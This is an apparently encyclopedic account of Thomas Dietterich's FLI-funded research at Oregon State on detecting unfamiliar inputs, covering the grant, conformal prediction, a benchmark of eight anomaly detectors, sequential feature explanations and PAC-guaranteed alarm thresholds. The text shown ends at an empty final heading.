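# Thomas Dietterich's project on anomaly detection and explanation for robust AI

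## The 2015 grant and the problem of unfamiliar inputs

*Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence via Anomaly Detection and Explanation* was a research project by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich and his colleagues at Oregon State University. It dealt with AI systems that receive inputs unlike anything in their training data. Such a system should detect the unfamiliar input, give people some explanation of why it raised an alarm, and act cautiously in the meantime. Anomaly detection means finding data points that look unlike the rest. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston-based non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, recommended $200,000 for the project in July 2015.

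Dietterich was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers. According to AIhub's *AI profiles an interview with Thomas Dietterich* (2019), he is best known for ensemble methods, which combine the outputs of many learned models.

### The grant and its terms

The FLI programme grew out of an open letter of January 2015, in which AI researchers called for work on keeping AI robust and beneficial. Elon Musk responded with $10 million. Nearly 300 applicants sought a share of it, Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. FLI selected 37 teams and planned to give them about $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker that contributed $1,186,000. FLI later gave the total for the round as $6.5 million in its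 *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* listing.

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) allowed projects to run for up to three years and capped university overhead at 15%. FLI wanted to fund research that ordinary funders, such as the US National Science Foundation, would probably not support. A $200,000 grant spread over three years comes to about $67,000 a year. Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme after a year and a half and said it was surprised that many three-year projects averaged only around $60,000 a year, less than it expected one graduate student to cost. The money also came one year at a time, and Dietterich's team described its second-year plans as conditional on renewal.

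Open Philanthropy had meanwhile become more worried about proposals that continue a group's existing work under a safety label, though it named no one. Dietterich's interest in the subject predated the grant. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), he described research on "competence modeling", which gives a machine a model of its own competence. He also discussed machines that consult people on difficult decisions, and said the main challenge is getting the machine to recognize which decisions are difficult. The 2015 proposal addressed much the same question with a more specific technical plan.

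Dietterich was motivated more by the risk of unreliable algorithms than by fear of superintelligence. In a March 2015 press release from Oregon State University, he called the idea of self-aware machines exterminating humanity more science fiction than fact. Of the algorithms behind self-driving cars and armed robots, he said, "The biggest risk is that those algorithms may not always work." That October, he and the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz published *Rise of Concerns About AI* in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. They listed five classes of near-term risk: software bugs, cyberattacks, machines that follow instructions too literally, badly managed handovers of control between people and machines, and economic disruption. They included unforeseen situations under software bugs and suggested a separate process that monitors the system and intervenes or alerts someone.

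In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, Dietterich (2015) argued that runaway self-improvement would not happen by accident, but that nobody could rule it out if people gave autonomy and resources to machines designed by other machines. FLI's call for proposals was open to someone with these views because it accepted work on near-term problems whose solutions might be first steps toward solving long-term ones.

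### Inputs that belong to no known class

*Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), the published version of Dietterich's presidential address to AAAI, divided the history of AI into three periods. Until the mid-1980s, researchers worked on "known knowns" such as chess, where the program has a complete description of its world. From about 1980, they turned to "known unknowns" such as a patient's disease, which a medical diagnosis program represents as a list of possible diseases with a probability for each. The third period concerns "unknown unknowns", aspects of the world that the system does not represent. Dietterich acknowledged partial support for the article from the FLI grant and two National Science Foundation grants.

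Dietterich argued that a more complete model will not eliminate unknown unknowns. Nobody can list every precondition of an action. For example, a car will start only if there is no potato in the tail pipe, among many other conditions. A more complex model also needs more training data to reach the same error rate.

Dietterich's own example came from freshwater insects. The US Environmental Protection Agency surveys stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies in streams to measure the streams' health. Specialists must identify each specimen at least to its genus, which is slow work. Dietterich's group trained a vision system on images of 54 taxonomic groups from the Pacific Northwest, and it did well on separate test images of those groups. But when the researchers considered using it on real net samples, they realised that these would also contain leaves, twigs, worms and insects from outside the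 54 groups.

The group had used discriminative training, which teaches a classifier where the boundaries between the known classes lie and nothing else. The 54 classes divide up the whole space of possible images, so a picture of a twig has to land in one of them. Probabilities do not help much. Suppose a smaller classifier knows only stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies, and gives some image raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The usual conversion, the softmax function, raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

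- stonefly: 54.6 / 58.3, about 94%
- caddisfly: 2.7 / 58.3, about 5%
- mayfly: 1 / 58.3, about 2%

The three shares add up to 100%, apart from rounding, whatever the picture shows. If it shows a twig, the classifier still puts 94% on stonefly, because the calculation leaves no share for "something else". Subtracting 10 from every score might be a fair way to register that the image resembles none of the three, but it leaves the shares unchanged. The 94% means only that stonefly fits much better than caddisfly or mayfly.

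Twigs sometimes fall near a boundary and get low confidence, but rejecting low-confidence images still produced many errors. The best balance the group found was an equal error rate of more than 20%, meaning that over a fifth of the known insects were labeled novel and over a fifth of the novel objects were labeled known insects.

The open category problem is the task of detecting, during use, inputs that belong to none of the classes in the training data. In *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) call such inputs "aliens" and inputs from the known classes "nominal".

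Dietterich's group put a separate anomaly detector in front of the classifier. The detector gives each input *x* an anomaly score A(*x*), which is higher for inputs that look more unusual compared with the training examples. If the score exceeds an alarm threshold τ, the system rejects the input; otherwise the classifier labels it. A missed alien is an unfamiliar input that scores below the threshold and gets a wrong label, and a false alarm is a nominal input that scores above it. For a given detector, lowering τ catches more aliens but causes more false alarms, so changing the threshold can't reduce both kinds of error at once.

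Detecting unfamiliar inputs could mean rejecting many familiar ones. The group trained a detector on images of the letters A and B, then tested it on the whole alphabet, with C to Z as the aliens. Dietterich reported that the system had to reject 50% of the genuine As and Bs to miss fewer than 5% of the aliens.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a related but broader task, means detecting inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training data, whether or not their class is new. A familiar stonefly under a new lamp is out of distribution, but the classifier may well label it correctly because the right label is still on its list, whereas a twig has no right label there. Gradual or wholesale changes are also easier to detect if one can wait, since a program can compare the latest batch of inputs with the previous one. That comparison doesn't help a self-driving car that meets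 a single strange object.

### What the team proposed

*AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016) prints the project's technical abstract, which covers classifiers and agents. For classifiers, the team planned to extend conformal prediction, an existing method that outputs a set of plausible labels, by feeding it scores from anomaly detectors, which was meant to handle both novel classes and arbitrary changes in the inputs. For reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial, error and reward, the team planned to develop algorithms that limit the risk from unknown unknowns. Such an agent would first make sure that its actions avoid unsafe outcomes, and only then look for the most rewarding course. By January 2017, the team's slides instead described the agent work in terms of imitation learning, where an agent copies demonstrated behaviour and the task is to notice a state the demonstrations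 never covered.

Both parts followed the principle that a system should monitor as many variables as possible, including ones that seem irrelevant to its task. A robot with no microphone cannot detect an odd noise from its motor, and an agent that tracks only its goal will not detect the side effects of reaching it. This principle is in some tension with Dietterich's warning that every addition to a model may introduce an error. Monitoring a variable for anomalies is less demanding than modelling it fully, but the system still needs data to learn the variable's normal behaviour.

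After an alarm, the system was to take a predetermined safe action and then ask a person for help. In a later interview on the same FLI page, Dietterich gave the example of a car that slows down and pulls off the road when it meets a strange object. He said that "generally speaking, removing energy from the system is a good idea," but he did not think any such action was safe everywhere. On an icy day, the strange object may be a blanket of snow, and before braking the car has to account for the ice, the traffic behind it and whether that traffic can stop in time.

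The fallback also determines how many false alarms people will put up with. Few people would use a system that stops for half of all familiar objects, as the letter detector would have done at its cautious setting. The grant work concentrated on raising the alarm. *Safe Behavior in Open Worlds*, a set of project slides by Fern, Dietterich and colleagues (2017), lists the choice of safety action and the problem of proving the combined system safe under possible collaborations, separate from the team's own next steps.

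### Conformal prediction and the first-year test

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed conformal prediction over several decades, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recounts. It wraps around an existing classifier. The user picks a tolerable error rate ε, say 5%, and the method returns a set of labels that should contain the true one 95% of the time. In the version the Oregon State team used, it works like this:

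1. Split the labelled data. Train the classifier on one part and keep the rest for calibration.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number for how badly a given label fits a given input. For a neural network, Fern and Dietterich, in *Toward Explainable Uncertainty*, divided the highest output among the other labels by the output for the label in question. For a random forest, in which many decision trees vote, they took the share of trees voting for something else.
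3. For each class, score the calibration examples that really belong to it, and set the class's threshold so that about 95% of those scores fall at or below it.
4. For a new input, try every label in turn and keep those whose score does not exceed the threshold for that class.

With the insect percentages above, the scores are about 0.05 for stonefly, 20 for caddisfly and 55 for mayfly. If the threshold for each class were 2, the output would be the set {stonefly}. A harder image might yield two labels or all three. It might also yield none, in which case the method abstains.

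The guarantee rests on a counting argument. With 99 calibration stoneflies and one new stonefly from the same source, the new one's score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in the ranking (ignoring ties). If the threshold is the 95th smallest calibration score, the new score will fall at or below it 95% of the time. This holds however good the classifier is, provided the new example is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information.

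A poor classifier can still satisfy the guarantee by returning every label every time. The team therefore also measured ambiguity, which is the number of labels in the set minus one, divided by the number of known classes minus one. A single label scores 0 and the full list scores 1. An empty set, the only sensible answer for an alien, scores slightly below 0.

With familiar classes, the method achieved its guaranteed accuracy, and ambiguity fell close to zero with little data. Fern and Dietterich tested random forests on four public data sets, ranging from 150 iris flowers in three classes to 2,310 image segments in eight. They also tested a convolutional network, a type of neural network for images, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

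They then withheld one class from each forest's training data and tested the forest on that class. In all but one case, the forests almost never abstained. As the training data grew, according to Kumar, the forests became very confident that the novel examples belonged to one of the known classes, even though more data usually improves a weak classifier. The network behaved similarly when the team gave it sprites from NetHack, a dungeon game whose tiny drawings are unrelated to CIFAR-10's photographs. It tended to choose a single CIFAR-10 class.

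The team presented these results mostly as learning curves on slides, over a handful of data sets, so they are better evidence of a pattern than of its size. Further trials went slightly better. On handwritten digits, a random forest abstained on some novel inputs, though Fern and colleagues called the result "far from perfect". They concluded that standard conformal prediction cannot reliably detect unknown unknowns.

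None of this contradicts the theorem. A twig is not exchangeable with 99 stoneflies, so the counting argument does not apply, and *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) treats the failure of exchangeability as a separate matter. The guarantee is also unsuited to detecting aliens, because it limits how often the method leaves out the true label, and an alien's true label was never available. If 10% of inputs are aliens and the method covers 95% of the others, overall coverage is 85.5% whether the method answers the aliens with an empty set or with a confident {stonefly}, so the theorem does not favour the empty set.

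The team proposed running two stages in series. An anomaly detector would supply the scores for a first round of conformal prediction with only two labels, known and unknown. If that round returned only {known}, the system would run ordinary conformal prediction over the classes, and if a single label remained, it would give that label as the answer. Any other outcome at either stage would raise an alarm. The team needed a good general-purpose detector, which it was looking for in a benchmark study of eight algorithms. It also needed a justified way to set the threshold without examples of future alien inputs. In 2016 Fern and Dietterich could only ask how to set the threshold and whether any guarantee was possible in an open world, and the group gave its first answer in 2018.

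## 2013–2016: Testing anomaly detectors and explaining their alarms

The research literature was little help in choosing a detector for the team's two-stage design. Many papers tested a new algorithm on a single application, often with data that other researchers could not access because of privacy or security rules. Others used synthetic data, which is tidier than real data. Some treated one class in a public classification dataset as anomalous, but most of these did not control how rare or obvious the anomalies were.

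Dietterich's group published its first attempt at a better test in 2013. Emmott, Das and colleagues extended it in *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (2015), then rebuilt it in 2016 with a new set of detectors and stricter statistics. In the 2016 version, they credit the FLI grant and a contract from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The figures below come from that version.

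### Building 25,685 test sets

The group started with 19 real datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection for machine learning research. Each had at least 1,000 data points and at most 200 numerical features (measured quantities). The researchers divided every dataset into normal and anomalous points. If a dataset had two classes, they used the smaller one as the anomalies. If it had many, they grouped the classes into two sets that were hard for a classifier to tell apart. If it had a numerical target, such as the quality of a wine, they split the data at the median.

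They wanted the anomalies to come from a different real-world process than the normal points, because a point in the tail of the normal points' distribution is unusual without being an anomaly. The median split does this least well, since a wine just above the median hardly comes from a different process than one just below it.

From each dataset they drew test sets of up to 6,000 points while varying four properties:

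- **Difficulty.** A classifier trained on the true labels estimated the probability that each point belonged to the other group. The average ranged from under 1/6 to over 1/2, where even a method that has seen the labels is usually wrong.
- **Rarity.** Anomalies made up between 0.1% and 10% of the points.
- **Clustering.** The measure is the logarithm of the normal points' variance divided by the anomalies' variance. It is positive when the anomalies sit closer together than the normal points do.
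- **Irrelevant features.** The researchers made useless features by picking a real one and giving each data point a random value from it. They added these until the average distance between points had grown by a factor of 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Distance grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, so doubling it takes four times as many. A dataset with 10 features gets 30 useless ones.

### Isolation Forest and the other seven detectors

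Each detector ranked an unlabeled mixture of normal and anomalous points from most to least anomalous. Isolation Forest, which Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou introduced in 2008, does this by building many trees of random cuts. For each tree, it picks a random feature, divides the data at a random value between that feature's lowest and highest, and repeats this on each part until points stand alone. A point that ends up alone after few cuts, on average over the trees, gets a high anomaly score.

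Suppose the data are the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20. The first cut falls somewhere between 1 and 20. It has a 16/19 chance, or 84%, of falling between 4 and 20, which isolates the 20 at once. Isolating the 3 takes at least two cuts, one on each side of it. The method doesn't compute distances or probabilities, which makes it fast on large datasets.

The other seven detectors came from four families:

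- **Density estimators** fit a probability distribution to the data and flag improbable points. Robust kernel density estimation places a small bump on each data point and limits the influence of outliers. The ensemble Gaussian mixture model averages many models, each of which describes the data as a few bell-shaped clusters.
- **Boundary methods** draw a border around most of the data. The group tested the one-class support vector machine and support vector data description, which looks for the smallest sphere that encloses most points after a mathematical transformation.
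- **Neighbour methods** look at the points nearby. Local Outlier Factor (LOF) compares a point's distance from its neighbours with their distances from their own. Angle-based outlier detection (ABOD) measures the angles between pairs of neighbours as seen from the point. From outside a cluster, the neighbours all lie in much the same direction, so the angles vary little.
- **Projection methods** include Isolation Forest in the group's classification, along with LODA, which projects the data onto random lines and makes a histogram on each.

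### What the comparison found

Emmott and colleagues evaluated detectors by AUC and average precision. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal point, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Average precision gives more weight to the top of the ranking, where an analyst would look first.

In 54% of the test sets, all eight detectors failed to beat a random ranking on at least one of the two measures at the strictest significance level, 0.001. On AUC alone, they all failed in 41%. The small number of anomalies explains part of this. A test set of 6,000 points with 0.1% anomalies contains only six, and a random ranking reaches an AUC of about 0.84 once in 1,000 tries, so a detector has to do better than that to pass at the 0.001 level. The source data also mattered. The failure rate was 99% for test sets made from a dataset on yeast proteins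 and 19% for those made from one on the layout of printed pages.

The group discarded the failed test sets before comparing detectors. It averaged AUC on a log-odds scale, and the table shows those averages converted back to ordinary AUC.

| Detector | All usable test sets | No added irrelevant features | Most irrelevant features | Tightly clustered anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
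| Ensemble Gaussian mixture | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| LOF | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Robust kernel density | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| ABOD | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| LODA | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Support vector data description | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

Isolation Forest came first overall, but only because of the irrelevant features. Without them, robust kernel density estimation, ABOD and the Gaussian mixture all did slightly better. Isolation Forest's advantage with irrelevant features was surprising because earlier papers, including one by its inventors, had suggested that it might fail when only a few of many features matter. The group said it had been unable to tune the two support vector methods well and did not conclude that they were poor algorithms.

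The tests with irrelevant features also showed a drawback of the project's principle that a system should monitor as many variables as possible. Robust kernel density estimation fell from 0.81 to 0.63 when the group added irrelevant features, and even Isolation Forest lost about a tenth. A microphone might pick up an odd sound from a robot's motor, but it also adds noise to the anomaly score while the motor is working normally.

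The source dataset mattered more to AUC than the detector did. The group fitted a statistical model that predicted AUC from the source dataset, the detector and the four properties, and it explained 50% of the variation. It explained 26% without the source dataset and 45% without the detector. For average precision, rarity mattered most. The researchers also showed how easily a careless or dishonest author's choice of datasets and metric could determine which detector came first. On four hand-picked source datasets, robust kernel density estimation ranked first by AUC and LODA ranked first by average precision.

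They then tried a trivial detector that scores each point by its distance from the mean of the data. On average, Isolation Forest's AUC was about 11% higher than this baseline's, and the next five detectors' AUCs were only 6% to 8% higher. Both support vector methods did worse than the baseline. Isolation Forest's advantage in average precision was larger, about 36%, so it put noticeably more anomalies near the top of the list. Still, they had hoped to find a strong off-the-shelf detector and instead learned that most of the detectors were measuring much the same thing.

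### Later comparisons

Later studies have confirmed the ranking in some settings but not in others. In *ADBench* (2022), Han, Hu and colleagues tested 14 unsupervised detectors on 57 datasets, some from the Oregon State collection, and found none statistically better than the rest. LOF worked best on anomalies that differed only from their immediate surroundings, and distance to the nearest neighbours worked best on anomalies far from all other points. Many later studies have reused these datasets. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) reports that Isolation Forest had a mean AUC of 0.762 on 47 of them, the highest of 16 established methods, while the paper's new method reached 0.777. LOF and ABOD scored about 0.66. On the smaller datasets in the collection, *RIFT* (2026) reports 0.756 for Isolation Forest, slightly above the new method it proposes.

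Isolation Forest ranks lower when detectors train on normal points only. In *MacrOData*, Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) tested 14 methods this way on 2,446 datasets, and Isolation Forest came 12th by average rank. The ensemble Gaussian mixture, another of the eight detectors from 2016, came second, almost level with OutFormer, a neural network pretrained on synthetic anomaly detection problems. In *From Zero to Hero*, the paper that introduced OutFormer, Ding, Wen and colleagues (2026) also trained on normal points only, using the ADBench datasets. Isolation Forest came 10th of 12, well behind LOF and a simple nearest-neighbour method.

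Clean training data probably accounts for much of this. If the data already contain a cluster of anomalies, a density estimator assigns that region a high density and scores it as normal, and each anomaly has close neighbours that make it look ordinary. Removing the anomalies from the training data eliminates both problems. The open category problem, the subject of Oregon State's FLI grant, is closer to this clean case. The insect classifier's training images came from the 54 known groups and contained no twigs. The 2016 study tested detectors on contaminated mixtures, so its recommendation of Isolation Forest for general use applies only partly to the open category problem.

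Later work supports the warning about the choice of data more than it supports the ranking. Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, compared seven detectors on 690 datasets while varying the selection of datasets, the detectors' settings, the evaluation measure and the random seed. Five of the seven came first in more than 10% of the configurations, and finding a configuration in which a given competitive detector won took at most eight random tries. The number of datasets and the detectors' settings mattered most. They advise using at least 200 datasets. The 2016 study was small by that standard, because its 25,685 test sets all came from 19 sources.

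### Explaining an alarm one feature at a time

An anomaly score alone doesn't show a human analyst where to look. A system can therefore miss a threat in two ways: the detector ranks it too low, or the analyst sees it among hundreds of measurements and dismisses it. Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2015) addressed the second failure in *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection*. They posted the paper early in 2015, months before the FLI award, and it lists no funder. The explanation part of the project therefore began with a method the group already had.

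A sequential feature explanation is an ordering of a data point's features. The analyst sees the value of the first feature, then the second as well, and so on until there is enough information to decide whether the point is an anomaly. The fewer features an analyst has to see before recognising a true anomaly, the better the explanation.

The method works with detectors that estimate a probability density. Let *f*(*S*) be the density the detector gives to the point's values on a set of features *S*, ignoring all the others. If *E* is the set of features already shown, the greedy method, called sequential marginal, shows next

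*e* = argmin *f*(*E* ∪ {*j*}), taken over all features *j* not in *E*.

At each step, it adds the feature that makes the combination chosen so far look least probable. A method that needs less computation ranks features by how improbable each value is on its own. A third method, dropout, removes each feature in turn and ranks first the one whose removal makes the point look most normal.

The difference shows up when an anomaly lies in a relationship between features. Suppose three features each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Features 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together, and feature 3 is independent of both. The point to explain is (1.7, −1.5, 1.6).

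- **Ranking singly.** The densities are 0.094 for feature 1, 0.130 for feature 2 and 0.111 for feature 3. The order is 1, 3, 2. After two features the analyst has seen two fairly high values and nothing alarming.
- **Greedy.** Feature 1 again comes first. Adding feature 3 would give a joint density of 0.094 × 0.111, about 0.01. Adding feature 2 gives about 3 × 10⁻¹², so feature 2 comes next and the broken correlation is visible at once. When feature 1 is 1.7, feature 2 should be about 1.5, and the actual value is seven standard deviations below that.
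- **Dropout.** Removing feature 1 or feature 2 raises the density from about 3 × 10⁻¹³ to more than 0.01, while removing feature 3 hardly changes it. Here dropout also gives 1, 2, 3.

Dropout works less well when a point is extreme in several features, because removing one leaves the point almost as improbable as before and the scores barely differ.

The greedy method does not guarantee a good ordering. In the journal version of the paper, Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2019) noted that one can construct examples in which the greedy ordering is arbitrarily bad. They also proved that finding the best ordering for a mathematical model of an analyst is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The method also requires a detector that can score any subset of the features. A Gaussian mixture does this with a simple formula, so the group used the ensemble Gaussian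 mixture for its experiments rather than Isolation Forest.

### Tests with a simulated analyst

The researchers replaced the human analyst with a program. For every possible subset of features, they trained a random forest of 500 trees on the true labels to estimate the probability that a point is normal. The program recognised an anomaly once that probability fell to a threshold of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and the researchers averaged the results over the three thresholds. They ran the simulation on more than 10,000 of the group's test sets, made from seven source datasets with 3 to 11 features, and explained the true anomalies that the detector ranked in its top 10%.

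All the methods beat a random ordering, often by a lot. The greedy method and single ranking were never significantly worse than dropout and were significantly better on four of the seven datasets. On a network intrusion dataset with about 620,000 connections and 4,000 attacks, both needed little more than one feature on average.

The greedy method clearly beat single ranking in the worked example, but the two performed almost identically on six of the seven datasets. The greedy method did slightly better on the seventh, which came from a gamma-ray telescope. There wasn't much room for improvement, since an ideal explanation would have needed only about one feature on most of the datasets. The journal version added two datasets with 36 and 50 features, and the greedy method did better than single ranking on both.

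A poor match between detector and analyst did more damage. Siddiqui and colleagues built a slower search that found better orderings according to the detector's density. On two datasets, the simulated analyst had to look at more features with these orderings than with the greedy ones, because they were better suited to explaining the detector's judgement, which the analyst did not share. When the researchers replaced the detector's density with the analyst's own probabilities, the greedy method came close to the best possible result on six of the seven datasets.

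The main limit of the approach is that a sequential feature explanation gives the reason the detector fired, and that reason may be unrelated to whether the alarm matters. An employee who prints and copies far more than usual is a statistical outlier, and the explanation will correctly point to the printing, but the employee may just be preparing for a conference. The experiments had no human participants. They also covered only true anomalies, so they give no evidence that explanations help an analyst dismiss false alarms, which in practice take up much of an analyst's time.

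### Learning from the analyst's answers

Siddiqui and colleagues suggested that closing the gap between outliers and interesting anomalies would presumably require analyst feedback. The group developed this idea in separate work around 2017 and 2018. The analyst marks the top alarm as interesting or not, and the program re-ranks the rest before showing the next one. With an Isolation Forest, the program can give every branch of every tree a weight and compute a point's score from the weights of the branches it passes through. If the analyst dismisses the employee who prints heavily, the program lowers the weights on that point's branches, and other employees who share those branches also move down the list.

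In the tests by Han and colleagues, most methods designed to use partial labels beat the best label-free detector once they had labels for 1% of the anomalies. But they warned that fully supervised detectors, which learn only from labelled examples, may miss kinds of anomaly that nobody has labelled. Analyst feedback carries a milder form of that risk for a system meant to notice unknown unknowns, because each answer shifts the ranking toward what analysts have already seen.

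## 2016–2022: How much data a detector needs and where to set the alarm

### Rare patterns and falling learning curves

Isolation Forest and similar detectors often work well on data with dozens of features after training on few examples. This is surprising if one thinks of them as estimating probability densities, because halving the error of a standard density estimate takes about 11 times as much data with 10 features and almost 12,000 times as much with 50.

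In 2016, Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues offered an explanation in *Finite Sample Complexity of Rare Pattern Anomaly Detection*, a paper partly supported by the FLI grant. They described a detector as a monitor of patterns, which are yes-or-no properties such as lying inside a particular box in the space of features. A point is anomalous if it fits a pattern that few data points fit, relative to the number that would fit it by chance.

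It takes much less data to estimate how often a pattern occurs than to estimate a density. The group proved that the data needed grow roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, a standard measure of how complex a set of patterns is. For the boxes that Isolation Forest uses, the VC dimension is twice the number of features, so going from 10 features to 50 takes roughly five times as much data. The data needed also grow as the smallest pattern shrinks, so the result doesn't cover arbitrarily small boxes.

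In tests on three datasets, performance levelled off at around 1,000 examples, about as fast with 50 features as with 9. In a few cases performance then fell. On space shuttle data, one scoring rule got steadily worse as the sample grew from 16 points to the largest size tested. Siddiqui and colleagues attributed this to a mismatch between statistical rarity and the anomalies people care about. With little data, the scores varied a lot between trials, but on average they happened to fit the true anomalies better than the stable scores the detector produced with more data.

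### Setting a threshold without labelled aliens

The team still needed a way to set the alarm threshold without examples of future aliens. Liu and colleagues, whose 2018 work FLI also helped fund, showed that two samples can replace labelled aliens. One is a clean sample of inputs from the known classes, and the other is an unlabelled sample of inputs met in use, of which a fraction α are aliens.

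Let F₀(*x*) be the share of nominal inputs with an anomaly score of *x* or less, F_a(*x*) the same share for aliens, and F_m(*x*) the share for the unlabelled mixture. The mixture contains only nominal inputs and aliens, so

F_m(*x*) = (1 − α) F₀(*x*) + α F_a(*x*),

and therefore

F_a(*x*) = (F_m(*x*) − (1 − α) F₀(*x*)) / α.

F_a(*x*) is the share of aliens that a threshold at *x* would miss. The algorithm scores both samples, estimates this share at every observed score, and picks the highest score at which the estimate is at most a chosen limit *q*. Of the thresholds that appear to meet the limit, this one causes the fewest false alarms.

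Suppose the mixture has 1,000 inputs and α is 0.1, so 100 are aliens and 900 are nominal. At some score, F_m is 0.86 and F₀ is 0.95. Then 860 inputs score at or below it, and about 855 of those (95% of 900) should be nominal. The other five are aliens. A threshold at that score misses 5% of the aliens and raises false alarms on 5% of the nominal inputs.

The result is sensitive to small errors. If 850 inputs had scored at or below the threshold instead of 860, the estimated miss rate would have been −5%, which is impossible. A one-point error in F_m becomes a ten-point error in F_a because the formula divides by α. The group tried a standard repair that forces the estimated curve to rise steadily between 0 and 1, but it made the results worse. In one simulated setting with 10% aliens and 10,000 points per sample, it raised false alarms from 2.7% to 19.2% and detection by only about one point.

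An error in α also shifts the threshold. If the user overestimates α as 0.12 in the example, the formula gives 880 nominal inputs, of which 836 score at or below the threshold. That leaves 24 of the 120 supposed aliens at or below it, an estimated miss rate of 20%. The algorithm then lowers the threshold to bring the estimate back to 5%, which increases false alarms. Overestimating α is still safer than underestimating it. If the user enters 0.09, the estimated miss rate is −5%, so the algorithm raises the threshold and misses more aliens than it should.

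### The theorem

The guarantee is of the "probably approximately correct" kind. Let η be the miss rate the user will accept. (Both versions of the paper once call η the target detection rate, but the theorem treats it as the permitted miss rate.) The user splits η into the algorithm's limit *q* and an allowance ε for sampling error, so that η = *q* + ε. If each sample has *n* points and

*n* > ½ · ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − α)/α)²,

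then with probability at least 1 − δ the threshold catches at least a share 1 − η of the aliens.

The proof starts from a known inequality that limits how far a measured score distribution can differ from the true one at any point. In the estimate of F_a, errors in F_m are multiplied by 1/α and errors in F₀ by (1 − α)/α. These factors sum to (2 − α)/α, which is 19 when α is 0.1. To keep the error in F_a below 2 percentage points, both measured curves must therefore be within about 0.1 points of the true ones. Because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, the number of samples required grows with the square of this combined factor.

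For a miss rate of at most 5%, with *q* = 0.03, ε = 0.02 and 95% confidence, each sample needs about 1.97 million points if 10% of inputs are aliens, and about 216 million if 1% are.

If the user knows only an upper bound on α, the guarantee still holds when the user enters that bound, provided that aliens do not tend to score lower than nominal inputs. The guarantee does not otherwise depend on the detector's quality. Even a detector that assigns random scores satisfies it, by raising an alarm on about 95% of all inputs.

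### What the experiments found

The group first simulated data with nine features, in which aliens differed from nominal points by a large shift in three or four randomly chosen features. The researchers ran Isolation Forest 100 times in each setting, aiming to detect 95% of the aliens. With 10,000 points per sample, the average detection rate was 95.1% when 10% of the points were aliens and 91.8% when 1% were. With only 100 points and 1% aliens, the rate was 71%, since such a sample contains about one alien.

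These results are much better than the theorem guarantees. In the setting with 10,000 points and 10% aliens, 95 of the 100 runs caught at least about 92% of the aliens. The theorem would require about 862,000 points per sample to guarantee that, and the gap is wider when aliens are rarer. The theorem requires more data because it covers every possible pair of score distributions and limits the error at every score, although only the error near the threshold matters.

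On real data, the main problem was false alarms. The researchers treated some classes in six UCI repository datasets and two image collections as known and the rest as aliens. In 2018, false alarm rates on the UCI datasets ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%. *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, the 2022 journal version by Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, gives a range of 0.06% to 85.05%. It used different sample sizes and describes fitting a separate forest to each known class, which may explain part of the change. The table shows its results for a 95% target.

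| Dataset | Points per sample | Detection, 10% aliens | False alarms, 10% aliens | Detection, 40% aliens | False alarms, 40% aliens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 8,777 | 95.2% | 0.2% | 95.1% | 0.1% |
| Page blocks | 1,112 | 90.5% | 18.8% | 94.7% | 16.0% |
| Optical digits | 1,492 | 90.8% | 23.1% | 94.9% | 21.6% |
| Letters | 802 | 89.8% | 23.6% | 94.3% | 24.4% |
| MNIST digits | 10,000 | 93.6% | 34.0% | 95.0% | 32.2% |
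| Landsat | 1,600 | 90.2% | 34.8% | 94.2% | 44.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 5,263 | 91.2% | 63.8% | 94.9% | 67.3% |
| Forest cover | 10,000 | 91.9% | 79.0% | 94.8% | 85.0% |

Detection came close to the target on every dataset once there were enough aliens in the mixture. False alarms depended almost entirely on how well the detector separated aliens from nominal inputs. On the forest cover data it barely separated them, and the system caught 92% of the aliens but also flagged 79% of the nominal inputs. Even the middling results would mean a lot of work for a specialist. At the rates for the letters data, 1,000 inputs with 100 aliens would produce about 90 correct alarms and 212 false ones.

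The experiments also confirmed that overestimating α greatly increases false alarms. On the shuttle data, setting α to 10.8% instead of the true 10% raised the detection rate from 95.2% to 99.8% and the false alarm rate from 0.2% to 17.4%.

### The claim of a 99% guarantee

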